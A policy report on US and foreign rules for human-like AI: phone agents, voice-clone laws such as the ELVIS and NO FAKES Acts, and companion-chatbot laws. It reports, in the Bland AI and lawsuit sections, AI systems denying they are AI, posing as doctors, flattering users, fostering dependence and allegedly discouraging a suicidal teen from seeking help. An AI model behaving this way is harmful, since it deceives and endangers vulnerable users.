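Companies such as Bland AI, Retell AI and PolyAI now sell agents that hold spoken conversations on a business's behalf. The rules depend first on who places the call. The 1991 law covers calls that a business makes, and the FCC has said that the law does not cover technology that answers incoming calls. A business therefore needs written consent to have an agent call a customer's cellphone about a new offer, but not to have the same agent, with the same voice, answer when the customer calls.

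State law fills part of the gap. Utah requires disclosure on request, and Maine requires that consumers be told if they might otherwise be misled. Both rules can apply to a voice agent. Since January 2025, California has also required automated calls to disclose when a prerecorded message uses an AI-generated voice, but it is unclear how far this covers an agent that composes its replies during the call. In 2026 Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont enacted disclosure laws for some AI-generated campaign messages, but these do not cover sales calls, such as those for insurance.

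These agents have not drawn the anger that Duplex did. The nearest equivalent came in June 2024, when Wired reported that Bland AI's agent would deny being an AI if instructed to pose as a human. Critics called this unethical, but no regulator is known to have acted against the company. Duplex had not denied being a machine, since nobody in its demonstration asked.

A lack of complaints would not show that people don't mind human-sounding phone agents, because a customer who is fooled doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Google's audience, by contrast, heard both ends of the call and knew which voice was synthetic. Robocall and complaint totals don't settle the question either, because they don't separate human-sounding agents from old-fashioned recordings. Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, roughly 13 each, and unwanted calls are the FCC's top consumer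 complaint.

### Why one case ended in a promise and the other in a ruling

The existing statute probably mattered most. The 1991 law protects businesses mainly against automated calls to their mobile phones, so a regulator who objected to Duplex calling a salon's landline would have had little legal basis to act. The fake Biden call went to ordinary voters, whom the law plainly protects. The FCC's later record supports this explanation. It interpreted an existing term in the law less than three weeks after the call, but it has not completed the new disclosure requirement in more than two years. The comparison is imperfect because the new requirement also faced industry opposition and a change of administration.

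The election explains the speed of the FCC's ruling better than the ruling itself. The FCC had nearly answered the question already, and the election gave it a reason to act before the next primaries. Elections can also create pressure to loosen rules. Club for Growth, for example, wanted its exemption in time for the midterms.

An identifiable victim seems to have mattered less than one might expect. By April 2023 news organisations were reporting on parents who had heard what seemed to be their kidnapped child on the phone. The FCC opened an inquiry seven months later, but it issued no ruling until a misleading message about a primary imitated President Biden's voice, which is surely a lesser harm. Biden's prominence may have made the difference, but so may his candidacy, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

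The culprits differed too. Google had a reputation to protect and an unfinished product it could easily change, so critics could get what they wanted by embarrassing it. Kramer had no product to fix, and a promise from him would not have stopped other robocallers.

For a company that sells calling agents today, the risk therefore depends heavily on whether the agents make calls or only answer them. If an agent that phones consumers causes a scandal, the FCC or a state attorney general can act under existing law, possibly within weeks. If the agent only answers calls, the more likely result is a promise from the company, perhaps followed by a state bill that takes a year or more to pass.

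## Rules on cloned voices

Laws on voice clones mainly protect the person whose voice is copied, whereas bot-disclosure laws protect the listener. A phone agent can sound human without sounding like anyone in particular, but a voice clone copies a real person, who can refuse permission, complain in public and sue. If that person sings or acts for a living, a union, a talent agent and a record company probably also have money at stake.

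Organised rights-holders seem to get narrower laws than scattered chatbot users do. The evidence that they also get them sooner is much weaker.

### The campaigns of 2023

American performers already had some protection against imitators. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a Ford commercial in which one of her former backing singers had imitated her. But such claims rest on state law, which varies a good deal. Federal copyright law protects a recording but not the voice on it, and it expressly allows soundalike recordings.

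In April 2023, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated vocals resembling Drake and The Weeknd. Universal Music Group got the streaming services to take it down, but it had no copyright in the voices. Music companies, unions and other groups had launched a joint lobby, the Human Artistry Campaign, in March 2023.

Actors also bargained through their union, SAG-AFTRA, which struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI copies of performers. The contract that ended the strike set terms of consent and pay for digital replicas. People who use companion chatbots can't win terms this way because they have no union and no employer to strike against.

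While the actors were still on strike, a group of senators circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on unauthorised replicas. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the draft set a minimum penalty of $5,000 per violation.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee, home of the Nashville music business, moved faster than Congress. Governor Bill Lee announced the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in January 2024 and signed it on 21 March, after both chambers of the state legislature passed it unanimously. It took effect that July.

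The act added voices to a 1984 law that already protected people's names and likenesses. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether it is the actual voice or a simulation. The act forbids people to publish or distribute someone's voice when they know that person has not authorised it. It also forbids them to distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The act therefore probably allows a general speech generator but not an app that sells unlicensed celebrity voices.

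A person whose voice is cloned may sue. A record company that has an exclusive contract with the artist may also sue, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) notes that the federal bill contains a similar provision. Letting record companies sue matters for enforcement because they have lawyers and a commercial reason to look for clones. California's SB 1001, by contrast, did not assign anyone to find undisclosed bots.

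The ELVIS Act is one of the few pure cases of regulatory backlash, since every duty it added on voices concerns the imitation of a person. It doesn't restrict most other human-like design. A company can give its bot a warm voice, a name and an invented childhood, as long as the voice isn't recognisably someone else's.

### Scarlett Johansson and "Sky"

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her".

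A week later Johansson published her account. Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the product, she had declined, and he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. Her lawyers had then asked OpenAI how it made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied copying her. It said another professional actress had recorded Sky in her own natural voice. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before Altman first approached Johansson.

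On that evidence, Sky was probably not a clone of Johansson. It had been available since September 2023 without much complaint. That changed in May because Johansson was famous and had a plausible grievance, which Altman's post had made more plausible. She apparently never sued, so no court decided whether the resemblance was unlawful.

As with Google Duplex, a well-known company gave way within days, and no binding restriction followed directly. OpenAI conceded even less than Google, since it kept the feature and its other voices. But Johansson called for legislation, and her supporters already had a federal bill they could support.

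### Other states and the courts

Later state laws were mostly as narrow as Tennessee's. California passed two in September 2024. One makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica, lacks a reasonably specific description of the use, and was negotiated without a lawyer or union representing the performer. The other protects dead performers. Illinois extended its existing law on commercial use of identity to digital replicas, and New York passed its own contract rules.

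Less famous people can use older laws too. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the speech company Lovo, alleging that it had sold clones made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims but allowed their claims under the state's civil rights and consumer protection laws to proceed. Private lawsuits don't count as regulatory backlash, but they also create legal costs for companies.

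### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's proposal covers everyone, famous or not. In June 2025 the three governing parties and six opposition parties agreed to give people rights over digital imitations of their faces and voices. The nine parties held more than 80% of the seats in parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices*. The draft that went to consultation that July had two provisions on deepfakes, one protecting artists' performances and the other protecting anyone's personal characteristics, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*.

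According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the Danish draft would require anyone who makes an imitation available to others to have the consent of the person imitated. The protection would last for 50 years after that person's death. Denmark would not need a new enforcement system, because an unauthorised imitation would become illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which already has rules for how platforms handle reports of such content.

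Satire and parody would remain lawful, but the draft's exemption for them did not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests (IP Helpdesk, 2026). Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the final bill keeps a similar limit.

The plan ran late despite that majority. Officials had expected the law to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the government did not introduce the bill until October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes the law will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Until parliament passes the bill, forecasters should not count Denmark as having a binding restriction.

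### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The federal bill has gone through four versions. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) lists the 2023 draft, the 2024 and 2025 bills, and the current bill, which senators introduced on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June.

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would give every individual a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. People could not sell this right while alive, but they could license it for up to ten years, or five for a minor. After death the right would pass to their heirs for ten years, and the heirs could renew it for up to 70 years if they kept using it.

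The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the text as the committee reported it, sets out who would be liable:

| Who | Minimum damages for an unauthorised replica |
|---|---|
| An individual who publishes it | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |

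Platforms could avoid liability by taking a replica down once they receive a valid notice. Those that host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the replica. Makers of AI tools would be liable only if they design or market a product chiefly to copy specific people without permission, or if the product has little other commercial use. A company that sells general voice software would therefore face much less legal risk than one that sells a tool for copying Scarlett Johansson's voice without her permission.

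Prominently labelling a clone as AI-generated would not protect a publisher from having to pay damages, because the label doesn't supply the consent of the person copied. The same label would satisfy most of the bot-disclosure laws described earlier.

The bill would also have made the Sky dispute riskier for OpenAI. It excuses a purely coincidental resemblance, unless the person is well known and has a commercially valuable voice. Johansson would still have had to show that listeners could readily identify the voice as hers, and that OpenAI knew it was an unauthorised replica or had deliberately avoided finding out. The other actress's recordings would have made the second point difficult to prove.

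### The objections

Most of the criticism is that platforms might delete lawful speech to be safe. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued in a statement to Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove too much and that its appeal procedure is unworkable. The bill's signature rules give her some support, since a person can demand a removal with an electronic signature, but a user who wants a video restored must sign on paper in front of a notary. However, anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000.

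The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized the 2025 version on similar grounds, warning that it would push platforms to filter uploads. Four senators from both parties also raised concerns in committee, mostly about free speech.

The sponsors answer that the bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. They have also revised it in response to critics. The latest revisions include an appeal procedure, an exemption for libraries and archives, and fixes for streaming services, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. These exemptions would help a satirist who gets to court, but they do less for one whose platform deletes a video to avoid a dispute.

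Platforms are divided over the bill. YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI endorse it, as do the big record companies, Disney and SAG-AFTRA. The platforms that endorse it may do so partly because it would pre-empt, or override, many future state laws on replicas. It would spare state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's, and NetChoice complains that this falls short of the uniform national standard the sponsors promised.

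On 30 September 2026 Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz had supported the bill in committee but now blocked it, arguing that it might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump posts, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and would help against online scams. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate does not appear to have passed it since.

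### Fraud

Scams that use cloned voices give the bill's sponsors an argument that also applies to people who aren't celebrities, but it is hard to tell how large the problem is. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. That total includes fake emails, texts and ordinary human callers, and it doesn't separate out losses involving cloned voices. It also understates impostor fraud overall, since many victims never report it.

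Experiments show more clearly that synthetic speech can fool people. In a 2023 study, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people. The listeners caught the fakes only 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The participants knew that some of the clips were fake, unlike a parent who answers a call from a cloned voice.

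Speech software has improved since. In a 2025 study of commercial voice clones, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who heard a clone and the real speaker judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time, a result that matters more to a fraudster.

The NO FAKES Act probably would not do much about scam calls that use cloned voices. Its liability rules focus on replicas made available to the public, and a call to one person may not qualify. Fraud is also already illegal, and a caller who hides from the police will be hard to sue. Concern about fraud helps the sponsors win votes for a bill that would mostly benefit people whose voices have commercial value.

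### Whether organised groups get faster laws

Rights-holders have obtained narrow laws on cloned voices. Requiring consent before a voice is copied is a simple demand, and it doesn't require legislators to decide how affectionate a chatbot may be. Companies that use anonymous or properly licensed voices can comply at little cost.

The evidence on speed is much weaker:

| Measure | Starting point | Position in December 2026 | Time taken |
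|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Announced January 2024 | Law since March 2024 | About ten weeks |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Introduced mid-2024 | Law since May 2025 | Under a year |
| Danish likeness rights | Agreed June 2025 | Bill introduced October 2026 | About 17 months so far |
| NO FAKES Act | Draft October 2023, introduced mid-2024 | Out of committee | Over three years from the draft so far |

The most useful comparison is with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It became law less than a year after its introduction, while the NO FAKES Act has waited more than two years. Both are federal bills, so differences between state and federal politics can't explain the gap. The TAKE IT DOWN Act moved faster even though its beneficiaries were scattered victims, many of them teenagers, with no industry like the record business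 behind them. Its subject was easier because few legislators want to defend such images. The first lady also helped to get it through the House, as Senator Amy Klobuchar recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*.

California and New York likewise passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025, although users had not organised to demand them. Sympathetic victims seem to speed up legislation at least as effectively as a trade association does.

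Organised interests may even slow a bill down. Record companies wanted the right to sue, streaming services wanted technical changes, libraries wanted an exemption and platforms wanted protection from liability. Each concession narrowed the bill and took time to negotiate. Blackburn's office also tried to add it to a larger package on child safety and pre-emption, which made its passage depend on harder disputes. In Tennessee the music industry had a friendly legislature and much less opposition.

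Cruz's objection alone is weak evidence that the NO FAKES Act will fail. Senator Cory Booker once blocked the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the same way, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked* records, and it still became law. But the NO FAKES Act has little time left, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce a fifth version.

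## US laws on companion chatbots

Before May 2025, no American state had a law on companion chatbots. By September 2026, twelve states had one, and New York and California had each added a second, stricter law. Much of the pressure for these laws came from bereaved parents, who made two boys' deaths public by suing chatbot companies.

### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with fictional characters, and had grown attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed their technology. She alleged that they had knowingly sold children a defective product. Much of the alleged defect was the characters' human-likeness, including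 claims to be real, declarations of love and, in one case, a character presented as a therapist.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge did not decide why Setzer died, because a judge considering whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* noted that Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in January 2026. Garcia's was among them, so it never reached trial. The companies did not publish the terms.

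Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that it discouraged him from seeking his parents' help, offered to draft a suicide note, and made him dependent on it through its memory, show of empathy and tendency to agree with him. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

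Raine used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant, while Character.AI sells conversations with characters. A law limited to companion apps could easily fail to cover ChatGPT, and some of the later laws have much wider definitions.

### What the suits have proved

No court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a user's death. The families' chat logs are good evidence of what the chatbots produced, but causation is harder to prove because the logs can't show what a user would have done without the chatbot. Even a jury that blamed the product might not specify whether the harm came from its human-like design, in the form of simulated affection, or from a failure to end the conversation and get help.

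Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, reviewed the research in *AI Chatbots* (2026). It found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though a growing number of studies report a correlation. JCOTS recommended legislation anyway, partly because legislators had waited too long to act on social media. Forecasters should therefore not expect legislators to wait for a verdict or a scientific consensus.

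### From lawsuits to laws

New York acted first, including a companion-chatbot law in its May 2025 budget, seven months after Garcia sued. Governor Kathy Hochul cited loneliness and teenagers' use of chatbots for emotional support, according to WSHU (2025), a public radio station. Raine's parents did not sue until August, so their case can't explain the law.

California's SB 243 also began before the Raine case. Its sponsors introduced it in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it. But Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that the bill drew more attention after the news about Raine and about internal Meta documents that described "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Raine's father, Matthew, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October.

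Raine's influence on the 2026 laws is much clearer. California named its second law after him. His parents campaigned for New York's law, and Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state Assembly, cited his death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The two laws came 13 and 14 months after the Raines sued.

The date of the lawsuit is more useful to a forecaster than the date of Setzer's death, because most people did not hear of him until the suit was filed eight months later. The suit gave legislators a named victim, chat logs they could quote and a company to blame.

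### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general have acted without waiting for new statutes. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to the main AI companies to demand safeguards for children, and Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over what it called deceptive and addictive design. Pennsylvania sued the company in May because a character named "Emilie" had presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida sued OpenAI in June.

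On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate human compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Some of the states ask the courts to restrict self-improving AI. OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

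These suits count as regulatory backlash because public authorities filed them and the allegations include simulated compassion, but they clearly mix that complaint with others. Florida's suit probably doesn't count, if JCOTS describes it fully. Florida alleges that OpenAI led people to think ChatGPT had clinical expertise, and that complaint isn't specific to human-like design because one could also make it about a search engine.

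Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Of the eight states, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed companion-chatbot laws, and none of those laws was in force yet. The other five relied on consumer-protection law alone, so a state can sue a company over human-like design without having a chatbot law. The states were also encouraged by a recent success, since Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

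In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and warn parents. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they don't restrict the chatbots and don't count as regulatory backlash.

The FTC appears to have published no findings from its orders to chatbot companies. JCOTS's August 2026 list of investigations described the orders but no result. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029, though one precedent is a weak guide.

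### The first two laws

The 2025 laws have similar aims but differ in whom they cover and who can enforce them.

| | New York's Article 47 | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Definition | AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters | AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship |
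| Reminders | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours, for everyone | A notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; for known minors, always a notice, plus a break reminder every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | A published protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer the user to help; annual reports to the state from July 2027 |
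| Minors | No separate rules | Reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual suggestions |
| Who may sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

New York's law covers only products that meet all three parts of its definition, so it may not cover a general assistant that remembers its users but never asks an unprompted question about their feelings. California's definition is based on what the system is capable of, which fits ChatGPT better. But SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, most video-game characters and some smart speakers.

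Industry representatives had asked for some of those exemptions, and JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support as a result. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill that Common Sense Media preferred, on the day he signed SB 243.

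Both laws are only partly about human-like design. They require reminders every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, which a plain search box wouldn't need, but their requirement to refer suicidal users to a helpline could apply to a search box too.

### Twelve states

Published counts differ on whether twelve companion chatbot laws have been enacted in total or in 2026 alone. In June, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that twelve were enacted in 2026, but it lists only eleven states, including New York and California, whose first laws date from 2025. Hawaii's bill was still awaiting the governor's signature.

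Twelve states have companion chatbot laws, two from 2025 and ten from 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists all twelve, including Hawaii, and *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) also gives twelve as the running total in July. JCOTS counts 16 chatbot laws by the end of July, probably because it includes laws on other kinds of chatbot, such as those that pose as therapists.

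| State | Enacted | In force | Bots covered | Reminders that the bot is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2025 | 2025 | Relationship bots | Every three hours |
| California | 2025 | 2026 | Relationship bots | Every three hours for minors |
| Colorado | 2026 | 2027 | Any conversational bot | Every three hours |
| Connecticut | 2026 | 2027 | Any conversational bot | Every three hours; hourly for minors |
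| Georgia | 2026 | 2027 | Relationship bots | Every three hours |
| Hawaii | 2026 | 2026 | Relationship bots | Disclosure required |
| Idaho | 2026 | 2027 | Any conversational bot | Every three hours for minors |
| Iowa | 2026 | 2027 | Any conversational bot | Every three hours |
| Nebraska | 2026 | 2027 | Any conversational bot | Every three hours for minors |
| Oregon | 2026 | 2027 | Relationship bots | Every three hours for minors |
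| Rhode Island | 2026 | 2027 | Relationship bots | Every three hours |
| Washington | 2026 | 2027 | Relationship bots | Every three hours; hourly for minors |

All twelve states require disclosure and a crisis protocol. All the laws except New York's first and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. These generally require companies to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, rewards for staying longer and emotional manipulation, and to provide tools for parents. A White House order of December 2025 discouraged state AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS thinks this led several states to focus on minors.

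The laws differ more in which bots they cover than in what they require. "Relationship bots" in the table have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The five broader laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which on its face includes every general assistant. Every state except Hawaii exempts bots used for business purposes or narrow functions, so most of these laws are unlikely to cover an agent that only takes bookings.

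Washington State's law is the strictest for adult users. It requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states forbid this only with minors. The difference matters most for role-play, where a company may be breaking the law if its character tells an adult "I'm a nurse in Seattle", even if the user asked for the story and a banner above it labels the character as AI.

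Connecticut has the strictest test for minors. It forbids offering them a companion bot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Other states mostly require companies to take reasonable measures against harmful output, so a firm that tested its filters has a defence when something gets through. Read literally, Connecticut's test could keep most companion bots away from minors, because language models are unpredictable and a determined teenager can get unexpected responses from them. A court may well read the test more leniently.

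Legislatures do not always get their way. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a companion-chatbot bill in June 2026.

### California's second law

Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot and requires companies that detect a threat of self-harm to alert parents (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must also assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, and families may sue over some violations. The law also restricts emotionally manipulative behaviour, so it is another mixed case.

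The California Senate passed Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to a State Senate press release. OpenAI also supported it. The law mostly requires procedures, and a large company can afford auditors and parental controls more easily than the maker of a small companion app can, which may help explain OpenAI's support.

The law will also affect adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

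### New York's ban on human-like features for minors

New York's second law, S9051B, goes further in restricting human-like design. The attorney general's office and Common Sense Media helped develop it, and the Assembly passed it unanimously in June 2026. Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. The last column below shows the result of the earlier search-box test for each.

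| Barred feature | Aimed at human-likeness? |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a human or living person or character, or feels human emotions | Yes |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Yes |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Yes |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Partly |
| Raising the user's emotions unprompted | Yes |
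| Using health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Partly |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Yes |
| Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general lists it in regulations | Yes |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse | No |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Partly |
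| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | No |
| Sexually explicit material | No |

Half of the list plainly concerns human-likeness. A disclosure law would let a bot tell a child that it missed her as long as a label identifies it as AI, but S9051B forbids the claim even with the label.

California's SB 243 would let Tansy, the invented bedtime app from the first section, keep its soft voice, memory and noon message if it gave the required notices and had a crisis protocol. Under S9051B, Tansy couldn't bring up a child's worries from the night before, and saying "I've been thinking about you" would probably break the rules on emotions and relationships.

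S9051B would leave in place much of what makes a chatbot seem human, because it doesn't directly restrict the ordinary conversational features that people mentioned most in the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. It also doesn't mention voices, names or the word "I", although a sufficiently lifelike voice might "suggest" that the bot is human.

Nobody yet knows how strictly New York will interpret such phrases. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a homework bot that says it prefers a pupil's second draft has arguably given a personal opinion, and one that opens with "Are you nervous about the exam?" has brought up the pupil's emotions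 unprompted.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The original bill would have let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50, but the final text does not. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text doesn't specify whether each message is a separate violation, so a company can't easily calculate its maximum liability. The attorney general can also bar more features by regulation, so the restrictions could tighten without another vote.

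### Adults and general assistants

S9051B applies not only to companion apps but to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", a description that fits ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The law exempts tools for customer service, research, technical help or efficiency, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so general assistants don't qualify for this exemption. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally.

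The law affects adults through its age checks. A company may offer the features barred for minors only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor and doesn't know otherwise. It must give the children's version to anyone whose age it hasn't checked. A user's own statement is enough to show that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including one that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must generally delete the data immediately afterwards.

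In New York, an adult who passes the age check can still have a chatbot that professes love and remembers everything. Adults in the other states also seem to face no limits on these features, apart from reminders and Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human. New York adults who refuse the check lose the features, even if they have used them for years. A companion app whose users value privacy could lose more business from this than from any reminder.

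Business groups opposed the bill. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from useful general tools. After the signing, a technology trade group warned that teenagers could lose access to tutoring (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). The warning is plausible for small firms, which may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to build a second version. OpenAI, by contrast, could adapt the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026.

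Steyer, who had dismissed SB 243 a year earlier, called S9051B the strongest law of its kind in the country. The law's breadth also makes it an obvious target for a court challenge.

### Congress

Congress has passed no law on companion chatbots. It came closest on 29 June 2026, when the House approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. The bill, which covers many online services, would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. For minors, they would also have to provide crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. These requirements are similar to those in California's SB 243, so they would change little in California but a good deal in states with no law on companion chatbots.

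A compromise would let states keep stricter laws (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026), but key senators opposed the House bill as too weak. They preferred the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give social media platforms a legal duty of care towards children. A Senate committee unanimously approved that bill on 5 August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), leaving the two chambers with different bills to reconcile.

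Two Senate bills deal with human-like chatbots more directly. Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff announced one of them, the SAFE KIDS Act, on 23 June. It would ban chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence. It would also require risk assessments, alerts to parents and yearly audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill resembles Adam's Law in these respects.

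The stricter GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions, require companion users to verify their age, and forbid any chatbot to claim to be human. In August 2026, ten months after its sponsors proposed it, JCOTS still listed it as only introduced. Like the NO FAKES Act, all these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

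## Companion rules in China, Europe and Australia

American companion laws mostly restrict products for minors and require little more than reminders for adults. China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, also forbid companies to make adults emotionally dependent on a companion service, and they require a safety assessment before launch. The European Commission has proposed requiring companies to avoid creating dependence in products that minors can use. Australia regulates companion apps mostly through rules on sexual and violent material, which apply equally to websites without human-like characters.

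### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services on 27 December 2025. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, on 10 April 2026.

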